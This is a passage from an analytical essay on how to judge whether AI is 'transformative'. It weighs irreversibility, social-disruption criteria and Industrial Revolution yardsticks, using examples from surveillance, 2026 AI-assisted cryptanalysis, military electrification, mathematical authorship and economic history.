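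Romania came close to testing whether a state could reverse this kind of change. In 1966, its government banned most abortions and made contraceptives hard to get. The birth rate nearly doubled within a year, but the ban did not make people want larger families, and the rate fell back over the following years as they found illegal ways around it. A new government repealed the ban within days of the dictator's fall in December 1989.

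### AI surveillance

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that widespread AI surveillance could permanently change policing and the powers of the state. Using the technology seems reversible, however. San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. Two years later, Facebook shut down its own system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Anyone could still obtain similar software, but people with enough authority had ended those uses.

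Surveillance becomes hard to reverse when a government uses it against the people who want to end it. A government that can identify everyone at a protest, and read the messages they sent beforehand, may be able to stop an opposition from forming, which would leave no group with the means to undo the change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that surveillance would go well beyond their lowest level of transformative AI if it produced a robust authoritarian state.

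East Germany gives some reason to doubt that watching people is enough to keep a government in power. In 1989, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million, yet the government collapsed within months of the first mass protests. But the Stasi needed people to listen to recordings, write reports and follow orders, and any of them could lose faith in the state. AI could do most of the listening and reporting. A government that had also automated its police or soldiers would depend on the cooperation of very few people.

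So the same cameras could belong at different levels in different countries. Installing them is reversible if a city can vote to remove them, but could be practically irreversible in a country where nobody can safely oppose them.

### The encryption results of 2026

The surveillance case is mostly about the future, but encryption offers a test from 2026. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. RSA, one of the older methods still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A user publishes a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the user's messages. Longer numbers, measured in bits, are much harder to factor.

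In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), then factored an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 processors at once. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the agents and the cryptographers working with them had found a cheaper way to forge signatures and another to factor keys. Neither effort broke a 2048-bit key.

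Another result came from new mathematics. HAWK was a proposed method of signing digital documents that its designers hoped would resist future quantum computers. Experts had already examined it for two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that the model Claude Mythos Preview then worked on it largely alone for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry. This reduced the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US government's standards process. The discovery did little harm to society because HAWK was still only a candidate.

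Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, are unaffected. The companies did not name the vulnerable methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common methods, is affected.

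The affected systems can be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Governments and companies have made such changes before. In 1998, campaigners built a machine that broke the US government's standard cipher in 56 hours, and by 2001 the government had adopted a stronger one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that the ability to swap algorithms is now the real measure of readiness.

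The knowledge is harder to withdraw. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, but everyone now knows there is something to find. Other countries have capable research labs, as the companies acknowledge, and a rediscovery would be enough to defeat the secrecy.

The exposure of messages already sent is the most clearly irreversible part. Tsai quotes a US National Security Agency advisory warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Changing a hospital's encryption next year won't protect patient records that somebody copied from its network last year.

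If the replacement goes well, most people will notice only a software update, and the episode will look more like 1998 than 1945. But cryptographers will have less reason to trust a method because it has survived years of expert attack, since HAWK had survived two years when AI found a weakness in 60 hours of machine time. It is therefore already reasonable to call AI narrowly transformative in cryptography. A larger claim would require evidence of serious harm, either from old secrets being exposed or from systems whose owners switched too late.

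### Electricity or nuclear weapons?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's military example at their lowest level is drone swarms and other autonomous weapons, which they compare to nuclear weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that a specific weapon is the wrong model for military AI as a whole. Horowitz had already compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine instead. Ding and Dafoe worked out what that comparison implies by studying how armed forces adopted electricity in the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

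Electricity changed many military tasks. Armies used it for searchlights and telegraphs, and navies used it to fire a ship's guns together from one trigger. It also made factories more productive, which helped them produce weapons. Nuclear fission had few military uses apart from the bomb, although the bomb's effects on strategy were complicated and hard to predict.

Electricity was also slow, as dates collected in a preprint by Ding and Dafoe (2021) show. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless sets by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

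Submarines, which appeared in the same period, are the comparison. The first modern one entered US service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines but fell far behind in military electrification. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans could follow Russian orders over the radio. Ding and Dafoe's explanation is that a small group of skilled engineers could give Russia good submarines, but electrifying its forces would have taken a strong electrical industry, which it didn't have.

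They expect AI's largest military effects to come in areas such as intelligence, logistics and communications, more than in autonomous weapons. They also expect countries with many AI engineers to gain most, whereas Horowitz thought that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies. They conclude that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main effects might not come until around the 2050s.

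The prediction about breadth is more convincing than the one about delay. Ding and Dafoe admit that they rely on a single case and that electricity had nothing like AI's autonomy. In the preprint, they also cite evidence that new general-purpose technologies have come to raise productivity sooner than they once did. The encryption results also cast doubt on the delay, because an intelligence agency may need only one good model and a small team to break a code. Some military effects could therefore arrive decades before the rest.

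Their work also shows a problem with the word "narrow". Warfare is one domain, so even a complete transformation of it would rank at the framework's lowest level. But armed forces have their own hospitals, factories, transport and communications, and electricity changed all of them. How broad a change looks depends on how finely one divides society, just as a patent's generality score depends on how the patent office divides technology.

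### Problems with the levels

In 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear plants now supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each level by what a technology has the *potential* to do. If somebody in 1954 had called nuclear power transformative, its disappointing history since then would not strictly prove them wrong, because it may have had potential that societies didn't use.

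They chose the word "potential" deliberately, because nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance and they wanted a term that people could use before the effects arrived. That is a fair reason, since a government that waits for proof of an irreversible change will act too late. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, also use atomic technology as their example, and argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it emerges. Potential therefore depends on circumstances as well as on the machine, and a claim about it is more useful if it names those conditions. Adding a probability and a date makes the claim testable. No outcome could show that "AI has the potential to transform education" is wrong, but a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong with claims like "There is a 30 per cent chance that most secondary pupils will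 learn mainly from AI tutors by 2035" can be judged on that record.

The levels also rank technologies as if breadth and extremity rose together. A technology has to be broad to reach the middle level, and both broad and extreme to reach the top. This leaves no separate place for technologies that are narrow and extreme, such as nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe such technologies as having an extreme impact on a narrow part of life, yet the levels put them at the bottom. A busy official could conclude that they deserve the least attention, even though a nuclear war could kill more people than any failure of the electricity grid.

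In the framework's defence, extremity at the top level refers to society-wide measures such as health and income, which a technology confined to one domain will rarely change. Nuclear weapons haven't changed them so far, because no country has used one in war since 1945. The better defence is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also wanted people to be explicit about breadth and extremity. A planner can do that without the levels, by rating a technology separately on breadth and extremity and noting how bad the worst case would be.

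The top level raises a different problem, because its analogues are whole revolutions. Historians don't credit any single invention with the Industrial Revolution, and many early cotton mills ran on water power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone agree that clusters of technologies seem to have caused changes of this size. They reply that AI is less a single technology than an underlying method that has produced a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn.

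This makes the top level possible for AI, but it complicates the comparison with electricity. If AI includes everything people build with machine learning, electricity should include motors, radio, refrigeration and computers. The case that electricity changed health and income is much stronger under that wider definition. The gap between the middle and top levels may therefore partly reflect how much the authors counted as one technology.

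### How the paper's expectations have held up

In the published version, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that AI would reach the middle level "over the next decade", or by about 2032. For the timing, they cited a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues about when AI would outperform people. Like Karnofsky, they inferred social change from a forecast of ability, but they also argued that the change could be fast because AI can spread through existing computers and networks, while electricity needed new wires.

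They named two plausible paths. One was offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to make decisions from a fixed set of records instead of by trial and error. A hospital might train such a system on past treatments and their results, without experimenting on patients. The other was scaled language models, which developers improve mainly by giving them more text and computing power.

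The leading general-purpose systems of 2026 descend from language models, and no system built mainly on offline reinforcement learning has had comparable reach. The guess about reinforcement learning was partly right, because developers now use it heavily to improve language models at tasks such as programming. But they mostly do this by rewarding the models for successful attempts rather than offline. Some also train models on fixed records of which answers people preferred, which is closely related to the offline method. Naming scaled language models before ChatGPT existed was a good prediction, especially since the 2019 preprint had pointed to reinforcement learning for the middle level.

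Taken literally, the definition already places AI in December 2026 at the middle level, because AI clearly has the *potential* to affect most of life irreversibly. Its actual effects support only the lowest level. The case for that level is good in cryptography and plausible in programming and mathematics, where people have changed how they work and seem unlikely to change back. The economy as a whole has not changed in this way, because most firms have yet to adopt AI. If every general-purpose AI system stopped working tomorrow, programmers would struggle to meet their deadlines and some companies would have to hire staff quickly, but people would still have water and electricity.

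The paper's forecast period ends in about six years. In one draft, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered a sudden jump to radically transformative AI very unlikely and expected smaller transformations first. If they were right, governments should get some warning, but a narrow transformation doesn't show whether a broader one will follow. Steam power went from pumping water out of mines to driving factories and railways, while nuclear weapons changed warfare without directly leading to anything broader.

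## Social disruption: criteria beyond the economy

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone look for signs of the larger transformations in figures such as productivity, income and health, but some important changes barely show up in those figures. Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing too. Ventilators let doctors keep such a patient's heart beating, but the doctors could not say whether the patient was alive. A medical committee eventually proposed a new category, brain death. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, included the ventilators and the doctors' salaries, but not the change in how people understood death.

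GDP misses changes in family life and politics. If the contraceptive pill allows a woman to finish a law degree, GDP will eventually include the fees she earns as a lawyer, but not her ability to decide when to have children. If smartphones lead people to expect a reply within the hour, or politicians to campaign in short videos, output may not change. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues, 2025) calls such changes "soft impacts". Hard impacts, such as pollution, are easier to measure and to trace to a cause, so regulators who look for measurable harm tend to overlook the soft ones.

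### From markets to society

The business scholar Clayton Christensen popularised the term "disruptive technology" in the 1990s and used it for a specific pattern. A new firm sells a product that most existing customers consider worse, such as a smaller computer disk that holds less. A few buyers want it because it is cheap or compact. The product improves until it is good enough for everyone else, and the established firms, which had focused on their best customers, lose the market. Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, notes that Christensen did not count Uber as disruptive, because it offered roughly what taxi passengers already wanted.

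A technology can completely disrupt a market but have little effect outside it. In *The Ethics of Disruptive Technologies* (2022), Hopster gives the example of single-serve coffee capsules, which upset the coffee trade in the 1990s but had only limited effects elsewhere, such as more plastic waste. In 2018, Beth-Anne Schuelke-Leech called such local changes first-order disruptions. Her second-order disruptions spread much further, into social relationships, organisations, public policy and the physical environment. They usually involve several technologies with uses in many industries. She did not think one of them alone could drive growth across a whole economy, though several together might.

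Hopster thinks that this still leaves out depth. A technology can affect many industries without making anyone rethink a basic belief, whereas the ventilator affected few industries but did make people rethink one. Hopster therefore defines social disruption as the breakdown of a settled state of affairs, which may be a norm, an institution, a relationship, a value or a concept. This is separate from technical novelty. Airliners changed society through decades of small improvements, while anti-lock brakes were a radical change for car makers that drivers barely noticed.

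Disruption also differs from transformation, which is a lasting change in structure and can be slow and orderly. Piped water took generations to reach nearly every home in rich countries. It saved people hours of carrying water, and few found the change disorienting. Disruption is faster and more confused, and it is sometimes temporary. When schools closed in 2020 because of Covid-19, parents and teachers improvised for months, and then most pupils returned to much the same kind of schooling as before.

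Some technologies have a huge influence on society mainly by keeping it as it is. Hopster calls such technologies "socially sustaining" and gives the example of wastewater treatment, which has changed little in a century and which cities could hardly do without. (Christensen also wrote of sustaining technologies, but meant ones that improve a product in ways its customers already value.) Whether a technology counts as sustaining depends on what one takes as the status quo. Wind and solar power sustain a way of life that uses a lot of energy, but they also disrupt the reliance on fossil fuels.

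### Sewage, the pill and AI

Hopster proposes seven criteria for judging how disruptive a technology is:

- Depth is how far it unsettles basic beliefs, norms, concepts and human abilities. The floppy disk changed an industry but no basic concept.
- Range is how many parts of society it affects. Powered exoskeletons might change how soldiers fight and not much else.
- Valence is how strongly people feel about its effects, good or bad. An artificial womb would stir up more feeling than a better battery.
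- Ethical salience is how far it raises moral problems that existing rules handle badly, as genome editing does.
- Uncertainty covers both how hard the effects are to foresee and how unsure people are of the right response.
- Pace is how quickly the changes come.
- Reversibility is how easily people could undo them. Changes that are harder to undo count as more disruptive.

A technology has to meet some of these criteria to count as disruptive, but no single one is necessary. The more criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them, the more disruptive it is. Hopster treats depth as a core criterion and reversibility as a subsidiary one, doesn't specify how much weight the others carry, and accepts that the list may be incomplete.

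The ratings below are rough judgements for rich countries. They cover wastewater treatment and AI as of December 2026, and the pill in the decades after its American approval in 1960.

| Criterion | Wastewater treatment | Contraceptive pill | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Low: challenges no basic belief | High: separated sex from reproduction | Medium: has put authorship and understanding in dispute |
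| Range | Low: supports most of life but is changing little of it | Medium: family, education and work, but not transport or food | High: schools, offices, research, healthcare, friendships |
| Valence | Low: people notice it when it fails | High: welcomed as freedom, condemned as sin | High: strong hopes and strong fears |
| Ethical salience | Low: mostly disputes about cost and pollution | High: sexual morality, women's rights, side effects | High: bias, deepfakes, responsibility for what agents do |
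| Uncertainty | Low: engineers know what it does | Medium: clear purpose, unexpected social effects | High: experts disagree about both effects and remedies |
| Pace | Low: basic methods are a century old | High: millions of users within a few years | High: chatbots became popular only from late 2022 |
| Difficulty of reversal | High: cities could not safely give it up | High: bans did not restore the old expectations | Medium: most firms could still go back |

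Wastewater treatment gets one high rating because it would be very hard to undo, but it is not disruptive, because it is part of ordinary city life. Its other ratings depend on the date. In the 1850s, sanitation would have scored high on valence, at least. Victorian reformers who wanted clean water and drains needed new taxes and new powers over private property, and many people hated the idea. *The Times* said in an 1854 editorial that it would rather take its chances with cholera than be bullied into health.

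The pill shows how a technology can disrupt the lives of people who never use it. *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, 2023) points out that even couples who did not use the pill married later once long courtships became practical. The book acknowledges that other social changes also contributed. The women's movement was growing at the same time, so the pill's high ratings probably reflect some changes that campaigners and legislators brought about.

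*Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (2026), by Coninx and Löhr, rates AI higher than the table does. They borrow depth, range, pace and reversibility from Hopster, add their own criterion of meaningfulness, and suggest that generative AI is particularly disruptive on all five. They are convincing about range and pace, but on reversibility they say little more than that AI's impact is unlikely to reverse. They may well be right, but most American firms had not adopted AI by the spring of 2026, so they had no adoption to reverse.

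### Who is the author of a proof?

The argument that AI has deep effects is easiest to examine in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that specialists had failed to solve. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that mathematicians and AI companies disagree about whose names belong on the resulting papers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

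There are reasons to name a human, a company or Claude as the author of a proof. A human author can lose their reputation if the proof is false, which gives readers some reason to trust it. A company can at least answer for its mistakes. Naming Claude may be the most accurate record of where the argument came from. The choice is hard because the word "author" used to cover several things that normally went together in a person, such as having the idea, deserving the credit and answering for errors. AI separates them, much as the ventilator made it possible for a heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped working.

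Mathematicians have seen a mild version of this before. For decades, Doron Zeilberger has listed a computer as an author of papers, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Colleagues could take that as a joke because they knew whose ideas were in the papers.

The Fields Medal winners argue that mathematicians solve problems for the sake of understanding, but someone who only needs a result, for instance to design an algorithm, can use it without understanding the proof. Mathematicians had a similar debate after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, but the field accepted the theorem. That is some reason to expect it to accept AI's proofs too, though in 1976 people had devised the argument and knew how it worked.

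These disputes are about what a profession values and whom it honours, so a low rating for depth would be wrong. But a high rating seems premature, because mathematics is a small field and journals might yet settle the authorship question with a simple disclosure rule. Coninx and Löhr find what may be a deeper change in personal life, where people have begun to treat chatbots as friends or romantic partners.

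### A definition based on disorientation

Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) revise Hopster's earlier account in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*. They propose a definition meant to pick out technologies that need ethical analysis specifically because they are disruptive, such as deepfakes, cultured meat and birth control. They emphasise that these technologies make it harder for people to know which norms apply and to coordinate with one another, and that some people have far fewer resources than others for coping with this.

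Deepfakes are an example of social disruption that goes beyond the economy. Suppose a woman gets a video call from someone who looks like her grandson and says he is in trouble and needs money. A few years ago, seeing his face would have been enough for her to know it was him. Now she can't be sure, and if it is him, he may not know how to prove it. A bank with the same problem can buy verification software and train its staff, but she has to find her own way to check who is calling, perhaps after losing her savings.

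Mathematicians face a milder form of this disruption. A hiring committee could once treat proving a difficult theorem as good evidence of a candidate's ability. If the candidate may have had help from AI, the committee needs another way to judge, and candidates need to know what it will be. Candidates with access to the strongest models will also find it easier to adjust.

The emphasis on disorientation developed gradually. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (2023), a chapter in van de Poel and colleagues' book, already included it in a description of social disruption. In 2025, Marchiori and colleagues, who included Hopster and Lundgren, defined socially disruptive technologies partly by the need for new ways of thinking about norms, and insisted that disruptiveness was neither good nor bad in itself. Anderson and colleagues now accept that disruption is usually bad in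 one narrow sense, because coping with it is a burden even when it leads to moral progress. That seems true of the pill, which forced couples, churches and doctors to work out new expectations, though few people today would want the old ones back.

The emphasis on disorientation also clarifies how a government could respond to disruption. It can publish interim rules or pay for the help people need to adapt. But a technology can do harm without confusing anyone. Protesters in a country with automated surveillance may understand what the cameras are for and what will happen to them. Planners would still need to consider irreversible changes in power separately.

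### Adding up the scores

Planners with limited budgets will want to turn the seven ratings into a ranking. If a low rating counts as 0, a medium one as 1 and a high one as 2, wastewater treatment gets 2 points out of 14, while the pill and AI get 12 each. The pill leads AI by 14 to 13 if depth counts double, and AI leads by the same score if uncertainty counts double instead. Nobody has agreed on the weights, and the criteria don't settle them, so the ratings can't establish which of the two ranks first. The ratings separate both more clearly from wastewater treatment, which comes last by a wide margin under all three weightings.

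Adding up the scores also counts some facts more than once. Hopster notes that people usually consider irreversible changes more morally serious, so irreversibility can raise two scores. Marchiori and colleagues accept such overlaps because they want a rough guide to discussion rather than a measuring instrument. They call their scores for several uses of AI speculative, and their scores for social scoring, in which AI rates people's conduct, account for nine dimensions although their list has only eight.

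A more serious objection is that several criteria measure people's reactions to a technology. Hopster suggests judging valence by the intensity of people's feelings, and ethical salience by the amount of ethical reflection a technology invites. Sex robots score high on both, though hardly anyone owns one. Air conditioning scores low, even though it helped millions of Americans settle in the hot states of the South and Southwest, which gained seats in Congress as a result. Hopster could reply that confusion and outrage are part of a disruption. That is a good defence of including uncertainty as a criterion, but a weaker one for valence and ethical salience, because a campaign or a film can change how people feel about a technology without changing what it does.

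Hopster also judges technologies by their potential, which causes the same problem as it does with Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels. In 2021, Hopster used blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin, as an example of wide range because it was expected to affect finance, government administration and industrial production. Five years later, few people outside finance have had to change anything because of it.

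### Relief for some

A single score also hides who gains and who loses. An AI translator lets an immigrant talk to a doctor without waiting a week for an interpreter, but the interpreter may lose their job. Marchiori and colleagues therefore add an eighth criterion, differential impact, which measures how unevenly a technology affects different groups. Van de Poel and colleagues mention banks that use AI to decide on loans, where a biased system may most harm people who already had trouble borrowing.

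Coninx and Löhr explain some of this unevenness by looking at how people adapt. When a technology upsets someone's way of life, they can move away, learn to live with the technology, or try to change it. Moving takes money and sometimes a visa, learning takes time and suitable equipment, and changing the technology takes influence over the companies or governments that control it. Some people also start from a worse position. An assistive device may bring immediate relief to a disabled person whose old routines were already a struggle, even though it requires new habits.

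Influence matters even in the choice of words. Camera phones and dating apps made it much easier to share intimate pictures of someone without consent, and victims had no good name for this abuse. Coninx and Löhr, drawing on later work by Hopster, object that the term that caught on, "revenge porn", reflects the perpetrator's point of view because it implies that the victim did something to deserve revenge. Many victims would have disagreed with a survey that counted the new term as a sign that society had adapted.

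## The Industrial Revolution and long waves as yardsticks

Hopster's criteria depend partly on how people feel about a technology. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution seems to avoid that problem, because historians can estimate lifespans, incomes and energy use before and after it. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and the level called radically transformative AI both rely on this comparison. But the Industrial Revolution was slower than its name suggests, and "comparable" can mean several things.

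### Life before and after

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017) compares human well-being and power over three thousand years using six measures: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share living in a democracy. War-making capacity stands in for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in a few hours can also fly passengers and goods. The table covers three of the six measures.

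| Measure | Around 1800 | Around 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World income per person, in 1990 dollars | Up to 200 | 679 | 6,539 |
| World life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | About 32 years | About 66 years |
| Daily energy use per person in the most developed part of the West | 38,000 kilocalories | 92,000 kilocalories | 230,000 kilocalories |

World income per person stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until the Industrial Revolution, then rose more than thirtyfold in two centuries, while life expectancy more than doubled. By contrast, a universal cure for cancer would add less than three years to life expectancy in the United States.

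The early figures are less precise than they look. Nobody recorded the world's life expectancy in 500 BCE, so Muehlhauser drew a smooth, slightly rising line through the range historians think likely. His income figures come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong's 1998 estimates, but DeLong (2017), in *Rethinking Productivity Growth*, put the gain since the agrarian age at only about twentyfold. That is still far larger than any earlier gain. Estimates of the gain depend on how one values goods that did not exist before. Nathan Rothschild, for example, was one of the richest people in the world, but he died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today.

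A bigger weakness is that the measures omit happiness, social life and slavery. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on the first two and gave up trying to estimate how many people were enslaved. At least one of these, slavery, worsened for decades. British mills bought much of their cotton from American plantations, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 900,000 in 1800 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

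### Morris's index of social development

Muehlhauser took his figures for energy and war from the historian Ian Morris, who built an index to compare East and West since the last ice age. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He adds that a higher score doesn't make people better or happier.

The index has four parts: energy use, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. Morris measures organisation by the size of the largest city, and information technology by how many people can read and calculate and how powerful their communication tools are. For each part, the region of the two that did better in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other score is in proportion. Americans used 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, counting food, fuel and raw materials, so one point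 equals 920 kilocalories. People in Britain used 38,000 in 1800, which is about 41 points.

To estimate the early values, Morris started with modern statistics and worked back to 1700. He then jumped to ancient Greece and Rome, where wages, house sizes and traces of pollution give some idea of what people consumed, and from there to the hunter-gatherers of the ice age. He filled the gaps last, partly by ruling out implausible figures. For 1700, for example, he guessed 32,000 kilocalories. If the true figure were above 35,000, the rise to 38,000 by 1800 would be too small to account for the extra energy that industry and transport were using by then. If it were below 30,000, it would be hard to explain the vigorous growth of trade and industry since 1400, when people were already using about 26,000.

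The Western score rose from 5 points in 10,000 BCE to 43 in the early Roman Empire. It then fell, and was still only 41 in 1700. It reached 51 by 1800, 170 by 1900, and 906 by 2000. Morris thinks farming societies had been stuck near an upper limit for nearly two thousand years, until British engineers learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the score by the same amount, development has been rising for most of the past 16,000 years, and rising faster over time. Morris warns that an ordinary graph is misleading because the line looks flat until about 1800 and then turns almost straight up. He therefore sees the past two centuries as an extreme case of very old growth, not a complete break with it. But the change of pace is huge on either scale. The score grew eightfold in the ten thousand years before the Roman peak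 and eighteenfold in the two centuries after 1800, about 70 times the earlier annual rate.

Some of the eighteenfold growth in the Western score since 1800 comes from how Morris weighted its parts. War-making and information technology made up less than 2 per cent of the score in 1800 and more than half of it in 2000. Without them, the score would have grown eightfold. Morris admits that his numbers are bound to be wrong, but thinks they are within 10 per cent. He says that errors of 20 per cent would ruin his argument about East and West. Errors of that size would hardly affect the comparison before and after industrialisation, which is the only one a forecaster of AI needs.

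### Three readings of "comparable"

On the least demanding reading, AI must change the world as much as the past two centuries did, however long that takes. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because an enormous change by 2100 could continue the existing trend, with or without AI. In 2010, Morris expected both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100. For the West, that would be about 5.5 times its score in 2000, after a 5.3-fold rise during the 20th century.

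A stricter reading is that AI must make the curves bend, as they did soon after 1800. This seems closer to what Karnofsky meant by a transition. Some economists prefer growth thresholds, which are attempts to specify how sharply the curves must bend.

The strictest is that all the measures must improve together. Muehlhauser was struck that they did so after 1800, since health, wealth and freedom could easily have diverged. They may have diverged in the agricultural revolution. People in the West used more than twice as much energy in 3000 BCE as in 10,000 BCE, but Karnofsky, writing on the blog Cold Takes, guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably as farming spread and more people came to live under strict hierarchies or in slavery. AI could likewise make societies much more powerful without making most people's lives better. A forecaster who expects something "comparable to the agricultural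 or industrial revolution" should say whether that means power or well-being, because the two revolutions Karnofsky named may have differed on this point.

### How slow the revolution was

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, found that steam had almost no effect on British growth for sixty years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Schoolbooks often start the Industrial Revolution with Watt. In 1800, British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower and water wheels 120,000. Steam power did not match water power until 1830, and even in 1870 almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton.

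Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth in output per worker among its sources. A machine's contribution as equipment is roughly its share of national income multiplied by the growth in its quantity per worker. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.1 per cent of national income, so they added just 0.004 percentage points to annual growth. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew only a little faster, at 5.2 per cent a year, but the engines' share of income had risen to 1.2 per cent, so they added 0.06 points.

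Crafts then added the savings from cheaper power and made the same calculation for railways. In total, steam contributed 0.01 percentage points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870, before falling to 0.21. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version, puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The main reason for the delay was cost, since a horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines and better boilers brought that down to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

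These calculations leave out some indirect effects, such as better engines helping manufacturers to gather in cities and steamships letting countries specialise in what they made best. Crafts expects that most of these effects came after 1850, so counting them would make steam's impact look larger but not earlier. Growth accounting also doesn't show how Britain would have fared without steam, since mill owners would presumably have built more water wheels.

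Productivity also grew slowly across the whole economy. Historians once thought that British total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts puts the growth rate at about 0.3 per cent a year for 1780 to 1831, and 0.75 per cent for the next four decades. Much of the growth in output before 1830 came from adding workers and equipment.

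A small effect from AI on productivity in its first years is therefore no evidence that its eventual effect will be small. Calling AI "as important as the steam engine" is also a far weaker claim than calling it "as important as the Industrial Revolution", because steam never accounted for most of British growth. By Crafts's method, computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1974 to 1990, well above steam's largest contribution. Economists at the time joked that they could see computers everywhere except in the statistics.

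AI could also affect growth sooner than steam did. Steam power per worker never grew much faster than 5 per cent a year, and Crafts notes that the age of steam had no Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If AI equipment earned only 1 per cent of national income but the amount of it per worker grew by 50 per cent a year, it would add half a percentage point to annual growth, more than steam ever did.

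Historians also disagree about why the revolution happened. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour by burning coal paid for itself in Britain and hardly anywhere else. Joel Mokyr puts more weight on a culture in which scientists and craftsmen shared useful knowledge. Kenneth Pomeranz stresses coal and the land Europe controlled in the Americas. Muehlhauser points out that the Greek inventor Heron built a working steam engine in antiquity and no industrial revolution followed. He assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused the bend in the curves, but says this is quite plausibly wrong.

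The dispute affects what to expect from AI. If Allen is right that invention depends on profit, AI will spread fastest where wages are high and computing is cheap. If Mokyr is right, a technology that speeds up the sharing and testing of ideas could matter more than one that replaces workers.

### What someone could have known in 1800

In his 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population*, Thomas Malthus argued that manufacturers could always make more goods to meet demand but farmers could not do the same with food, so population growth would keep most people poor. This described the previous several thousand years well. Morris notes the irony that this limit began to ease during Malthus's lifetime.

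The figures would not have helped him much. British real wages probably fell between 1750 and 1800, and world income per person was still within the range of ancient times. Some people did sense a change. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, told a visitor in 1776 that he sold the power all the world wanted, and a French diplomat wrote in 1799 that an industrial revolution had begun in France. But Boulton had a commercial interest in his claim, and excited people are often wrong. The first balloons to carry passengers over Paris, in 1783, drew far bigger crowds than any steam engine but changed very little.

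An observer in 1800 could have learned most from the cotton industry. The price of fine cotton yarn had fallen by about half between 1786 and 1796, so the observer could reasonably have concluded that machines had transformed spinning, but could only have guessed that they were about to transform everything else. Steam power would have been a misleading indicator, because its cost barely changed over the next thirty years.

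A forecaster in December 2026 is in a similar position, with better data. AI has changed programming and parts of mathematics, much as machines had changed spinning, and its cost is falling far faster than that of steam power in 1800. That is a reason to take the possibility of another industrial revolution seriously. But the lack of a change in national economic trends can't be evidence for one, because every technology that came to nothing also began without a visible effect on the economy.

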